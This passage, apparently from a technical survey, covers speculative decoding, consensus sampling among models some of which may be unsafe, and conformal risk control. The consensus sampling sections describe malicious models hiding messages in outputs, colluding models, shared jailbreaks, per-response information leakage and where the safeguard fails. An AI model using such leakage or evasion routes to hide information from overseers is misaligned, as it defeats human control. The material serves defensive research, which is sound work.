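The gain in speed depends on how many tokens each pass of the target model yields. If the sampler accepts each of N draft tokens with the same probability a, a pass yields (1 − a^(N+1))/(1 − a) tokens on average, including the replacement or extra token. With a = 0.65 and five draft tokens, the average is 2.64. In practice, acceptance varies with position in the draft, and the draft model's own running time reduces the gain.

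Kumar and colleagues remove much of this delay by preparing new drafts for the likely outcomes of a check while the check is still running. Their system was on average 30 percent faster than the strongest speculative baselines and up to five times as fast as ordinary decoding. It runs the draft model on an additional GPU, so part of the gain comes from extra hardware.

Developers can also train the draft model to be closer to the target. *TVP* (Sharma, 2026) notes that TV is a poor objective early in training, because it gives almost no learning signal for tokens to which the draft model wrongly assigns near-zero probability. An objective that starts close to KL divergence and gradually turns into TV increased the number of accepted tokens by 9.8 percent over standard fine-tuning. Accepting more tokens makes decoding faster without changing the output distribution.

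### Relaxed verification

Relaxed verification accepts more draft tokens by allowing the output distribution to move away from the target. In the simplest version, the sampler replaces p in the exact rule with a mixture that has weight w on the target:

mixture(x) = w × p(x) + (1 − w) × q(x)

The sampler now returns tokens from this mixture. The mixture differs from the draft distribution by w × (p(x) − q(x)) and from the target by (1 − w) × (q(x) − p(x)), so

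- acceptance rate = 1 − w × TV
- shift from the target = (1 − w) × TV

where TV is the distance between the draft and target distributions. In the example, w = 0.8 raises the acceptance rate from 65 to 72 percent and shifts the output by 0.07. With five draft tokens, each pass then yields 3.07 tokens instead of 2.64.

Under the mixture rule, the rejection rate and the shift add up to TV, so raising the acceptance rate by one percentage point increases the shift by 0.01. No rule can make this sum smaller than TV. By the coupling argument, the rejection rate is at least the distance from the draft distribution to the output distribution. By the triangle inequality, that distance plus the distance from the output to the target is at least TV. Wang, Kasa and colleagues (2026) prove in *DIVERSED* that the mixture rule reaches this minimum for every w.

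The limit is on TV, which can stay small even when a rare harm becomes much more probable. In the example, the probability of D rises from 1 percent to 0.8 × 0.010 + 0.2 × 0.069 = 2.2 percent. If a harm has a probability of one in a million under the target and one in a thousand under the draft model, the same 0.2 weight on the draft model makes it about 200 times as probable. An operator who relaxes the rule therefore needs safety evidence about the draft model too. The shift also applies to every token, so with a shift of 0.07 per token, the limit on TV for the whole sequence reaches 0.97 after 50 tokens.

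*Hibana* (2026), a system for running models on devices whose processors share memory, uses a rule that limits relative changes instead. Its control parameter s caps each next-token likelihood ratio at exp(s), and s = 0 gives the exact rule. The relaxation applies only to the target model's two highest-scoring tokens, and to the second only if its score is close to the first's. At s = 0.5, the system accepted 26 to 43 percent more tokens per pass with no clear loss of accuracy. This setting caps the ratio at 1.65 per token, but the caps multiply, so the ratio for a ten-token sequence is only guaranteed not to exceed about 148.

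### Speed and quality in practice

Wang, Kasa and colleagues compared a fixed mixture weight w with a small network that chooses w for each token. They trained the network with a reward for good answers and a high acceptance rate. The table shows acceptance rates and accuracy on GSM8K at temperature 1 for three pairs of target and draft models.

| Rule | Llama 8B / 1B | Qwen 8B / 0.6B | Gemma 12B / 4B |
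|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 44.6% accepted, 67% correct | 59.6%, 91% | 84.2%, 92% |
| Fixed weight | 69.5%, 66% | 67.6%, 86% | 87.6%, 91% |
| Learned weight | 72.6%, 67% | 76.5%, 88% | 90.7%, 92% |

For the Llama pair, the fixed weight raised acceptance by about 25 percentage points. By the identity above, the average next-token distribution moved by roughly 0.25, yet accuracy fell by only one point, perhaps because many of the accepted tokens were harmless changes of wording. The Qwen pair's accuracy fell by five points, although its distribution moved much less. The learned weights also transferred badly. With weights trained on news summaries, the Llama pair kept its high acceptance rate on GSM8K but solved only 62 percent of the problems.

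These experiments measured the time to produce a fixed number of tokens, so they did not capture changes in answer length. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured length directly for five relaxed rules, not including the mixture, on six benchmarks with twelve pairs of models, for a total of 360 combinations. At the most relaxed settings, the rules accepted on average 1.34 times as many tokens per pass but made answers 1.54 times as long.

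The average is high because of some extreme cases, such as one rule that made Llama's answers 4 to 13 times as long with certain draft models. The median increase in length was only 8 percent. Even so, the median saving in target passes was 7 percent, and 114 of the 360 combinations needed more passes than the exact rule. Accuracy fell by at least two points in 198 of the 300 combinations with an accuracy measure.

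The additional text was mostly reasoning, and it did not help. Forcing 1,132 relaxed runs that were still reasoning near their length limit to stop and answer raised the number of correct answers from 126 to 439. For four of the five rules, the tokens that only the relaxed rule accepted had a median probability of 0.01 to 0.09 under the target. The fifth rule mostly admitted the target's most or second most probable token, and it also rejected some tokens that the exact rule would accept. It saved 14 percent of the passes on average and lost only half a percentage point of accuracy.

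The draft model matters as much as the acceptance rule. Many systems draft with a small add-on that reads the target model's internal state and cannot write text alone. *TriSpec* (2026) reports that even mildly relaxing the rule can noticeably reduce accuracy with single-layer drafters of this kind. In tests by Wang, Xu and colleagues, small standalone Qwen models drafting for a larger Qwen model saved 10 to 46 percent of the passes, and accuracy fell in only 10 of 50 combinations.

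Relaxation also means the model has to be evaluated again. Xia and colleagues found that changing the number of draft tokens, which doesn't alter the output distribution, affected speed about as much as relaxation did, or more. An operator should therefore tune the draft length first, especially for a general-purpose model whose safety tests are expensive to repeat.

### Consensus sampling

Speculative decoding requires a target model that the operator already trusts. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers an operator who has several models and believes that some are safe, but does not know which. The paper focuses mainly on harm that nobody can detect by inspecting an output, such as a message hidden in an image or a planted weakness in a program. Comparing the models' probabilities can still reveal such harm, because a model that deliberately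 produces a harmful output may assign it a much higher probability than the other models do.

The operator has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe. The control parameter is R, the maximum number of rounds. Each round has three steps:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw a candidate y from it.
2. Compute the probability of y under all k models.
3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

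If no round accepts a candidate, the sampler abstains, which means that it returns no answer.

Suppose two of three models follow the medical reference distribution and the third always returns D. Picking a model at random would give a harmful response 34 percent of the time. With s = 2, consensus sampling accepts candidate D with probability 0.01/0.34, or about 3 percent, because the two smallest probabilities of D are both 0.01. The two smallest probabilities of A are 0 and 0.50, which average 0.25, so A is accepted with probability 0.25/0.333, or 75 percent. The acceptance probability is the same for B and C.

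### The limits on risk and abstention

Write g(y) for the average of the s smallest probabilities of y, and Z for the sum of g(y) over all outputs. The exact output distribution then follows in four steps:

1. The average of all k probabilities is the chance that y is the candidate in a given round. Multiplying it by the acceptance probability leaves g(y), so a round returns y with probability g(y).
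2. A round returns some output with probability Z. All R rounds fail with probability (1 − Z)^R, which is the abstention rate.
3. The sampler reaches round r with probability (1 − Z)^(r−1). The total probability of y is therefore g(y) × (1 + (1 − Z) + … + (1 − Z)^(R−1)), which is at most R × g(y).
4. For each output, the average of the s smallest probabilities is at most the average over any fixed group of s models. Adding this up over the harmful outputs and choosing the s safest models as the group gives

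probability of harm ≤ R × the average probability of harm under the s safest models

This holds for any definition of harm, and the operator never has to specify one. It also holds no matter how malicious the other k − s models are. The proof doesn't require the s models to be perfectly safe, but the bound is useful only if their average risk is well below 1/R.

In the example, Z is 0.505. With one round, the procedure gives a harmful response 1 percent of the time and abstains 49.5 percent of the time. With five rounds, it gives a harmful response 1.9 percent of the time and abstains 3.0 percent of the time, and the bound on harm is 5 percent.

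The bound is loose for large R because the sum in step 3 equals (1 − (1 − Z)^R)/Z, which never exceeds 1/Z. Kalai and colleagues prove that no sampler that always returns an output can guarantee a factor smaller than 1/Z. Any distribution other than g(y)/Z would have to give some output a probability above g(y)/Z, which would exceed 1/Z times the average probability under the s models that assign that output the lowest probabilities.

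### What Z measures

With two models and s = 1, g(y) is the smaller of the two probabilities, and Z is the overlap of the models, or 1 − TV. For the reference and tilted distributions, Z is 0.65, so the procedure abstains 35 percent of the time with one round, 12 percent with two and 4 percent with three.

With more models, Z depends partly on the unsafe ones, which can lower it by assigning zero probability to good answers. A safe majority limits this effect. Suppose two of three models are safe and s = 2. For any output y, at least two of the three probabilities are no lower than the smaller of the two safe models' probabilities. The second-smallest probability is therefore at least that large, so g(y) is at least half the smaller safe probability. Summing over outputs shows that Z is at least half the overlap of the safe models. If that overlap is 0.2, the abstention rate is at most 0.9^R.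 In general, when s is more than half of k, Z is at least the overlap of the safe models divided by s.

Without a safe majority, only the limit on harm still holds, and the sampler can abstain more often than the other limit allows. For example, with two models and s = 1, if the unsafe model puts all its probability on an output the safe model never returns, Z is zero and the sampler always abstains.

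### Changing the number of rounds

The number of rounds has no effect on the relative probabilities of the answers. It only determines how much probability goes to abstention. When R increases, every answer becomes more probable by the same factor and only abstention becomes less probable, so

TV between R and R′ rounds = |(1 − Z)^R − (1 − Z)^R′|

For Z = 0.2, going from 5 to 10 rounds lowers the abstention rate from 0.328 to 0.107, so the TV distance between the two output distributions is 0.22. The probability of every answer, harmful or not, rises by a factor of 0.893/0.672 = 1.33. The general limit on harm doubles, so an operator who knows Z can predict the increase in harm much more tightly. The operator can estimate Z from the share of rounds in which a candidate is accepted.

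### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on strings of 64 random bits. They used two safe sources, one uniform and one that slightly favoured 1s over 0s, and an unsafe source whose strings concealed a secret of 1 to 16 bits. They ran 20,000 trials per setting, so the 95 percent intervals extend less than one percentage point either way.

Consensus sampling suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, as the theory predicts. A one-bit secret appears by chance in half of the uniform source's strings, so the models' probabilities hardly distinguish the unsafe source. A 16-bit secret appears by chance about once in 65,000 strings. The two safe sources overlap by about 0.87, so the formula gives a Z of about 0.44 for long secrets. The predicted abstention rate then falls from 56 percent with one round to about 6 percent with five.

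The second experiment used the image model Janus-Pro-7B on 30 prompts. Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a fictitious credit card number in each of its images. The brackets in the table give 95 percent intervals.

| Method | Abstention (%) | Images with a hidden number (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0 [0, 12] | 33 [17, 53] |
| Consensus, R = 1 | 37 [20, 56] | 0 [0, 12] |
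| Consensus, R = 2 | 23 [10, 42] | 0 [0, 12] |
| Consensus, R = 3 | 10 [2, 27] | 0 [0, 12] |
| Consensus, R = 4 | 0 [0, 12] | 0 [0, 12] |

With only 30 prompts, the data alone cannot rule out a hidden number in up to 12 percent of the images. The test was also easy because both ordinary sources used the same model, so they overlapped completely, and because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1, which made it as conspicuous as possible. Under these conditions Z is about 0.5, and the predicted abstention rates of 50, 25, 12.5 and 6 percent all lie within or very close to the intervals. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check.

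### Where consensus sampling falls short

The main obstacle is low overlap between models, because small per-token differences add up over a long response. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2023) that found very little overlap even between models trained in the same way. Low overlap increases computation and reduces safety. If Z is 0.001, the sampler needs about 700 rounds to answer half the time, and by then an answer can be about 500 times as probable as it is on average under the safe models.

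Short or tightly constrained answers, such as yes/no answers or chemical formulas, should have more overlap. For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest that the large models write short hints and that a small model that is unlikely to hide anything use them to write the response. They leave developing such systems to future work.

The guarantee also applies to one response at a time, so both risk and leaked information accumulate over repeated calls. The sampler behaves as if the safe models had drawn R candidates and the unsafe models could influence only which one it returns, or whether it abstains. With R + 1 possible outcomes, each response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. For four rounds (R = 4), this is at most about 2.3 bits, so the 67-bit number from the image experiment could leak over about 29 responses.

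Finally, the s safest models must be safe on the given prompt. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger has to plant the same one in more than k − s models to defeat the method. But some jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass safety training) work on many models, and agreement between models then offers little protection.

### Reliable Consensus Sampling

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, a variant that always returns an answer instead of abstaining. It runs the same R rounds but keeps the rejected candidates. If every round fails, it shortlists up to s candidates with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign it, and it returns the candidate with the largest total.

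The paper claims that this keeps the risk under control, and proves the limit

probability of harm ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ

where ρ is the probability that the fallback step returns a harmful output. It calls the last term negligible because (1 − Z)^R shrinks exponentially as R grows. But (1 − Z)^R is also the abstention rate of ordinary consensus sampling. The term is negligible only when ordinary consensus sampling almost never abstains, and then there is no problem to solve. In the paper's own tests with a minority of unsafe models, ordinary consensus sampling abstained 72 percent of the time.

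The fallback can also favour the unsafe model. In the medical example with two reference models and one that always returns D, the two methods give the following results.

| Rounds | Consensus sampling: harmful | Consensus sampling: abstains | Reliable variant: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 49.5% | 34.0% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 24.5% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 3.3% |

With one round, the variant returns its only candidate even if that candidate failed the test, so it does no better than picking a model at random. With two rounds, it returns D whenever D is on the shortlist, because the unsafe model gives D a probability of 1. The difference between the methods is small only when abstention is already rare.

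The paper reports that its variant achieves a much higher "safe rate", the share of all runs that end with a response from a safe model. Abstentions therefore count as failures. Subtracting the safe rate and the abstention rate from 100 percent gives the share of runs that end with a response from an unsafe model.

| Unsafe models | Consensus sampling: safe / abstained / unsafe source (%) | Reliable variant: safe / unsafe source (%) |
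|---|---|---|
| A minority | 20.4 / 71.8 / 7.8 | 82.9 / 17.1 |
| Half | 15.8 / 72.5 / 11.7 | 81.5 / 18.5 |
| Colluding | 1.5 / 83.0 / 15.6 | 67.9 / 32.1 |

The variant returned responses from unsafe models more often in all three settings, about twice as often in the first and third. It looks better if we count only the runs that produced an answer. When unsafe models colluded, 68 percent of the variant's answers came from safe models, compared with about 9 percent for ordinary consensus sampling. Neither figure measures harm, because consensus sampling is designed to accept a response from an unsafe model if the other models assign it a similar probability, and such a response may be harmless. The experiments also simulated the unsafe models by perturbing the probabilities of safe ones.

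An operator who cannot accept abstentions could fall back on a separate model with a known low risk. This raises the overall risk by at most the abstention rate times the fallback model's risk. The unsafe models have no influence on what the fallback returns. If the sampler abstains 72 percent of the time and the fallback model is harmful 1 percent of the time, the increase is at most 0.72 percentage points.

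## Setting a parameter from calibration data

Operators often choose a setting using past cases that they have labelled, called the calibration data. They work out how much loss each setting would have caused on these cases and pick one that keeps the loss acceptable. However, a setting can look safe by luck, especially if the operator tries many, and the next case may come from a different distribution from the calibration data.

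### A threshold with a guarantee

Suppose the medical system withholds any answer whose confidence score is below a cutoff. The loss is 1 if it shows a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, so a higher cutoff can only lower the loss. Conformal risk control chooses the least cautious cutoff for which

(sum of the calibration losses + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration cases, B is the largest possible loss and α is the risk tolerance. With 99 cases, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the operator takes the lowest cutoff that would have let through at most four harmful answers. With fewer than 19 cases, no cutoff passes even if no answer was harmful, and the system falls back on its most cautious setting.

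The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. *Conformal Risk Control* proves this for any model and any score, provided that more caution never increases the loss, the most cautious setting always meets the target, and the n + 1 cases are exchangeable. Cases are exchangeable if changing their order does not change their joint distribution, as with independent draws from one source. The proof has four steps:

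1. Imagine an operator who also knows the next case and picks the least cautious cutoff at which the average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α.
2. This cutoff depends only on which cases are in the collection and not on their order. By exchangeability, each of them is equally likely to be the next case, so the expected loss on the next case is the average over the collection, which is at most α.
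3. The real operator doesn't know the next loss and uses B in its place. The real cutoff is therefore at least as cautious as the imagined one.
4. More caution never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the real cutoff is also at most α.

The rule is only slightly stricter than the target α requires. For independent cases with nonnegative losses that rarely jump at the same cutoff, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). In four experiments, each with 1,000 random splits of the data, the average loss was very close to the target.

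| Task | Loss | Calibration cases | Target | Mean loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining gut polyps | Share of polyp pixels missed | 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.0987 | 0.0114 |
| Labelling objects in photos | Share of labels missed | 4,000 | 0.10 | 0.0996 | 0.0052 |
| Classifying images in a hierarchy | Distance from the true class | 30,000 | 0.05 | 0.0499 | 0.0011 |
| Answering questions | 1 minus the best word-overlap score | 2,500 | 0.30 | 0.2996 | 0.0150 |

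The last column matters because the guarantee holds only on average, over both possible calibration sets and the next case. So an operator who calibrates once may get a cutoff whose true risk is somewhat above the target.

### Total variation bounds for shifted data

If the next case comes from a different distribution, step 2 of the proof fails. *Conformal Risk Control* limits the damage with

expected loss ≤ α + B × (TV₁ + TV₂ + … + TVₙ)

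where TVᵢ is the total variation distance between the distribution of calibration case i and that of the next case. The bound adds up the distances because its proof replaces every calibration case with a draw from the next case's distribution, and each replacement can change the expected loss by up to B × TVᵢ. More calibration data therefore makes the bound worse.

The paper states this bound for any sequence of cases, but adding up the distances is valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose a fair coin toss decides whether 20 calibration cases are all easy or all hard, and the next case is always the other type. Each case, taken alone, is equally likely to be easy or hard, so all the distances are zero. But after 20 easy cases, the rule selects the least conservative cutoff, and the next case is hard. If that cutoff always fails on hard cases, the expected loss is 0.5, even with a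 target of 0.1.

The bound of Farinhas and colleagues avoids both problems by using a weighted average:

expected loss ≤ α + (B − A) × (v₁d₁ + v₂d₂ + … + vₙdₙ)

Here A is the smallest possible loss, and dᵢ is the TV between the whole sequence of cases and the same sequence with case i and the next case swapped. The operator gives each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, and vᵢ = wᵢ/(1 + w₁ + … + wₙ). If every weight is 1, every vᵢ is 1/(n + 1). In the coin-toss example each dᵢ is 1, so the bound exceeds 1 and gives no guarantee, as it should.

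For independent cases, dᵢ is at most 2 × TVᵢ. Farinhas and colleagues describe the earlier bound as a special case of theirs with equal weights, but their bound is smaller, because its added term is smaller by a factor of (n + 1)/2.

If all the calibration cases come from one distribution and the next case comes independently from another, replacing only the next case gives an even tighter bound, which is α + B × TV by the bounded-loss inequality. The table compares the three bounds for 1,000 calibration cases, α = 0.05 and losses between 0 and 1.

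| TV between each calibration case and the next case | Sum | Average | Replacing only the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.150 | 0.0502 | 0.0501 |
| 0.001 | none | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.070 | 0.060 |
| 0.1 | none | 0.250 | 0.150 |
| 0.35 | none | 0.749 | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | none | none | 0.550 |

The summed bound is vacuous once the TV reaches 0.00095, a shift too small to notice in most applications. The averaged bound becomes vacuous at about 0.475. Even the best of the three bounds gives an operator little assurance in the medical example, where the TV between the reference and tilted distributions is 0.35 and the bound is 0.40, eight times the target.

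### Weighting the cases that resemble the next one

Weights help when some calibration cases are closer to the next case than others. Suppose the data drift, so that the TV between the next case and the one k steps before it is at most 0.0001 × k. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound of Farinhas and colleagues adds 0.10 to the target. If the weights fall by 1 percent with each step back in time, the bound adds 0.02. But the weights then sum to 99, so the correction for the unknown next loss rises from 0.001 to 0.01, as if the operator had only 99 cases.

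Farinhas and colleagues tested such weights on simulated data with ten possible labels and a target of 0.2 for the share of labels missed. The table gives the average loss over ten trials.

| Data | Equal weights | Weights that fall by 1 percent per step |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 0.191 | 0.181 |
| Two abrupt changes | 0.246 | 0.196 |
| Gradual drift | 0.225 | 0.182 |

The weighted rule met the target in all three settings, though it was somewhat more cautious than necessary when there was no shift. On records of electricity transfers between two Australian states, it also stayed close to its target during a noisy period in which the unweighted rule exceeded the target. In a question-answering task, weighting calibration questions by their similarity to the new question reduced the average number of candidate answers from 24.6 to 23.0 at the same loss.

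These weights are guesses about which cases are relevant. The theorem explains why the weighted rule works better, but the operator usually doesn't know the TV distances and so can't use the theorem to work out how large the remaining excess is.

### Reweighting by likelihood ratios

An operator who knows the likelihood ratio between the two distributions can correct for the shift exactly. *Conformal Risk Control* gives two ways to do this. One applies when the ratio has a known maximum c. The operator multiplies each calibration loss by the ratio for that case and applies the usual rule with cB in place of B. The expected loss under the new distribution is then at most α, as long as the most cautious setting still meets the target after the multiplication.

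In the medical example, c is 6.88 for the tilted distribution. With 1,000 cases, the correction is 6.88/1,001, or about 0.007. The operator keeps the guarantee of 0.05, whereas the TV bound allowed 0.40. But the rule needs at least 137 calibration cases, instead of 19, before any cutoff can pass.

The second method works when the operator sees the new input x before applying the cutoff and only the distribution of inputs has changed. It picks the least cautious cutoff for which

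(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ + w(x) × B) / (sum of wᵢ + w(x)) ≤ α

where wᵢ and w(x) are the likelihood ratios of the calibration inputs and the new input. The ratio doesn't need a maximum here, because an input with a very large ratio simply gets a more cautious cutoff. The method suits a system that writes an answer and then decides whether to show it. The answer can count as part of the input, since whether it is harmful does not depend on which sampler wrote it.

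Neither method gives a strict guarantee if the operator has to estimate the ratios. For long texts, even a known ratio can be so large that no realistic amount of calibration data is enough.

### When more caution can increase the loss

The proof of conformal risk control assumes that the loss never rises as the procedure becomes more cautious, but many losses do not meet this condition. Suppose an answer contains two true claims with low confidence and one false claim with high confidence. Raising the confidence cutoff removes the true claims first, so the share of false claims among those that remain rises from one third to one.

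Without this assumption, the usual rule can fail badly. Suppose there are ten calibration cases, a target of 0.2, and 1,000 bold settings, each of which causes a loss of 1 in half of all cases, independently of the others. A setting passes if it causes at most one loss in the ten cases. Each has only about a 1 percent chance of passing, but at least one of the 1,000 almost certainly will. The rule then picks a setting with an expected loss of 0.5. *Conformal Risk Control* uses a similar construction to show that the loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum.

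Prinster and colleagues change the direction of the search. Their generalised rule starts at the most cautious setting, moves towards bolder ones, and stops before the first one that fails. In the example it would usually stop at once, because the first bold setting has only a 1 percent chance of passing.

Even this is not enough in general. They construct three loss functions for which the expected loss is 1.5 times the target, since leaving out a different case each time leads the rule to exactly the setting that is worst for the missing case. The guarantee needs two more quantities:

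- K limits how fast the loss changes with the setting. If the setting moves by an amount h, no case's loss changes by more than K × h.
- ε measures replace-one stability, the average distance the chosen setting moves when another case takes the place of one calibration case.

The expected loss is then at most α + Kε. The average loss over all n + 1 cases is at most α at any fixed setting at least as cautious as the imagined operator's. The real setting depends on which case is missing from the calibration data, but on average it stays within about ε of a common setting, and each deviation adds at most K times its size to the loss. With K = 2, ε = 0.005 and a target of 0.05, the expected loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.06.

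An operator who knows K can lower the target in advance to offset the excess. K is usually unknown, because it describes how the outside world responds to the setting.

### A parameter that changes the outputs

In the examples so far, the parameter acts on an existing output, for instance by hiding it. A temperature or a number of candidates instead affects how likely each output is, but not its loss.

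The obvious approach is to estimate the risk at every setting by reweighting data from the reference system, then deploy the boldest setting that seems safe. But this favours settings whose risk the data happen to understate. Conformal policy control, the main method of Prinster and colleagues, is a way of making the choice that accounts for this bias. A policy here is a rule that gives an output distribution for each situation. The operator needs two of them:

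- a safe policy, whose expected loss is already at most α
- an improved policy, which may come from any kind of training and may be unsafe

The safe policy can be an earlier deployment or a simple default. If the operator knows little about its risk, the target has to be loose enough that the policy still meets it.

The method mixes the two policies by capping their likelihood ratio at β:

capped(y) = min(new(y), β × safe(y)) / ψ

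where ψ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The next table uses the reference distribution of the medical example as the safe policy and the tilted distribution of strength 1 as the improved one.

| Cap β | A | B | C | D (harmful) | Mean score | Largest likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.190 | 0.010 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.263 | 0.429 | 0.292 | 0.015 | 1.06 | 1.54 |
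| 2 | 0.201 | 0.328 | 0.447 | 0.024 | 1.29 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 0.178 | 0.291 | 0.500 | 0.031 | 1.38 | 3.12 |
| 6.88 | 0.171 | 0.279 | 0.481 | 0.069 | 1.45 | 6.88 |

For a cap of 2, the smaller values are 0.171, 0.279, 0.380 and 0.020. Dividing each by their sum, 0.850, gives the third row. Raising the cap from 2 to 3 increases the probability of harm from 2.4 to 3.1 percent, and the total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.06.

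As the last column shows, rescaling raises the largest likelihood ratio of the finished policy slightly above β, to β/ψ. An operator who wants to promise that no output becomes more than twice as probable therefore needs a cap below 2.

The capped policy also has a lower mean score than a quantilizer with the same level of risk: 1.38, compared with 1.66 for a quantilizer with a maximum ratio of 3.12. But a quantilizer needs a score for every candidate, while the cap needs only the two policies' probabilities.

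Acceptance sampling does not require computing ψ. The system can draw y from the improved policy and accept it with probability min(1, β × safe(y)/new(y)), so the overall chance that a draw is accepted is ψ. Or it can draw y from the safe policy and accept it with probability min(1, new(y)/(β × safe(y))), which makes the overall chance ψ/β. The second method is faster when β is below 1. When β is 2, the first method needs about 1.2 draws on average and the second about 2.4.

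For text, the cap applies to the whole response, so it does not compound from token to token as per-token caps do. But if the two models rarely write the same text, sampling at a low cap may take a great many draws.

### Choosing the cap

The operator labels n outputs of the safe policy and computes each one's weight wᵢ, its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe one. A cap passes if

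(sum of wᵢ × lossᵢ + w_max × B) / (sum of wᵢ + w_max) ≤ α

where w_max is the largest weight that the next output could have. The search starts at the smallest cap, where the capped policy equals the safe one, and raises it until a cap fails.

Suppose 1,000 reference responses contain each answer in exactly its expected proportion, including ten copies of D, and the target is 0.03. The left-hand side is 0.026 at a cap of 2 and 0.034 at a cap of 3. The search stops at a cap of about 2.62, where the true probability of harm is 2.7 percent.

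With 11 copies of D instead of ten, the chosen cap would be about 2.27. With only five, it would be about 4.8, and the true probability of harm would be about 5 percent, well above the target. A sample of 1,000 contains five or fewer copies about 7 percent of the time. The guarantee allows this because it applies to the average over samples, and other samples produce overly cautious caps. An operator who calibrates once and then answers millions of questions may prefer a method that meets the target with high probability, such as Learn Then Test, which Prinster and colleagues use for comparison. Such methods are usually more cautious.

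The rule also needs a lot of data to certify that harm is very rare. Because w_max is at least 1, a target of 0.0001 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases, even if none of the outputs is harmful. If the operator has other evidence that the safe policy causes harm at most once in a million outputs, the limit from the maximum likelihood ratio gives a much stronger guarantee without any calibration.

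### The smoothness condition

The guarantee for policies resembles α + Kε but measures everything in relative terms. For an arbitrary control parameter β, Prinster and colleagues require that any two settings β and β′, and any output y that has a positive probability at both, satisfy

|ln p(y; β′) − ln p(y; β)| ≤ K × |ln β′ − ln β|

If the parameter changes by a factor f, no output's probability may change by more than a factor of f to the power K. This condition limits each output's likelihood ratio, so it is stricter than a limit on TV. If no probability changes by more than a factor of c in either direction, TV (half the L1 distance) is at most (c − 1)/(c + 1), but a limit on TV does not limit how much each probability can change as a ratio.

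Exponential tilting meets the condition. If β = e^t, where t is the strength, then K is the range of the scores, which is 3 in the medical example. Best-of-n sampling with continuous scores does not meet the condition for any K. Adding candidates reduces the probability of outputs near the bottom of the ranking by an unbounded factor, although the TV between neighbouring values of n is small.

The theorem states that

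expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε

The factor max(α, B − α) is the largest possible distance between a loss and the target α. The number ε is an upper bound on the average of (larger setting / smaller setting)^K − 1, where the two settings are those chosen before and after one calibration case is replaced. For small changes, this quantity is about K times the relative change in the setting, so K has the same role as in the earlier bound. If replacing a case always changes the setting by 2 percent, a target of 0.05 with B = 1 gives a limit of 0.069 for K = 1 and 0.088 for K = 2.

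The theorem also assumes that all the policies can return the same outputs, which rules out quantilizers. An operator can make the improved policy meet this requirement by mixing in a small share of the safe policy.

The likelihood-ratio cap needs no separate smoothness assumption because it always satisfies the condition with K = 1:

1. Raise the cap from β to a larger value β′. For every output, min(new, β × safe) either stays the same or grows, by at most a factor of β′/β.
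2. The normaliser ψ is the sum of these values, so it also grows by a factor between 1 and β′/β.
3. The probability of an output is the first quantity divided by the second. It can therefore rise or fall by at most a factor of β′/β.

Between caps of 2 and 3, this factor is 1.5, so TV is at most 0.2. The actual TV is 0.06, and the probability of D rises by a factor of 1.33. The operator can verify this smoothness from the formula alone, but the K in the bound for hidden or filtered outputs depends on unknown losses.

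The bound still depends on how much the cap changes when one calibration response is replaced. In the calibration example, replacing a harmless response with a harmful one changes the cap by about 15 percent. Most replacements swap one harmless response for another and barely change it, so the average relative change is roughly 1 percent. The theorem then limits the expected loss to about 0.04 for a target of 0.03.

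### Experiments with calibrated settings

Prinster and colleagues tested the generalised threshold rule on medical answers written by GPT-3.5-Turbo, which another model had broken into single claims. The loss was again the share of false claims. Over 25 random splits, the rule kept the average loss at or below every target they tried. It also retained at least as many true claims as Learn Then Test and a version of conformal risk control that replaces each loss with the largest loss at any more cautious setting.

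The other three experiments used the cap on the likelihood ratio:

- In active learning, a model chose which records to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm motion, aerofoil noise and healthcare use. The researchers declared some records off limits and set a target of 0.2 for the rate of violations. The capped policy met the target while its prediction error fell, and in some cases it ended with a lower error than the uncapped policy.
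- In sequence design, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols that had to satisfy constraints modelled on those of real biomolecules. Without a cap, the share of invalid proposals rose above 80 percent. With targets above 0.6, the capped policies found slightly better sequences than the uncapped one, probably because they wasted fewer trials.
- In a two-dimensional optimisation task with a target of 0.4, the capped method stayed well below the target at sampling temperatures of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The standard method exceeded it at all three, and its reward was about the same or lower.

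These results support the claim that the cap can control a risk without searching for the right penalty or temperature. But they cover common failures, with targets of 20 percent or more, and a violation in these tasks wastes a trial without hurting anyone.

The implementation also departs from the theorem. After the first round, the calibration data come from several earlier policies, and the exact weights require a sum over every possible order of the data. The implementation instead treats all past policies as a single mixture and estimates w_max from a sample, which can give too low a value. The paper also recommends monitoring for changes in the situations themselves and recalibrating when they occur.

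### Controllers updated in episodes

In control engineering, the calibrated parameter can change the errors it is meant to cover. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that rely on an imperfect model of a physical system. Such a controller keeps a safety margin r, which should be at least as large as the model's error. An operator can run an existing controller, record the largest model error in each run, and set r so that the largest error in the next run stays below r with probability 1 − α. But a controller with the new margin behaves differently, so it visits other states and may encounter larger errors.

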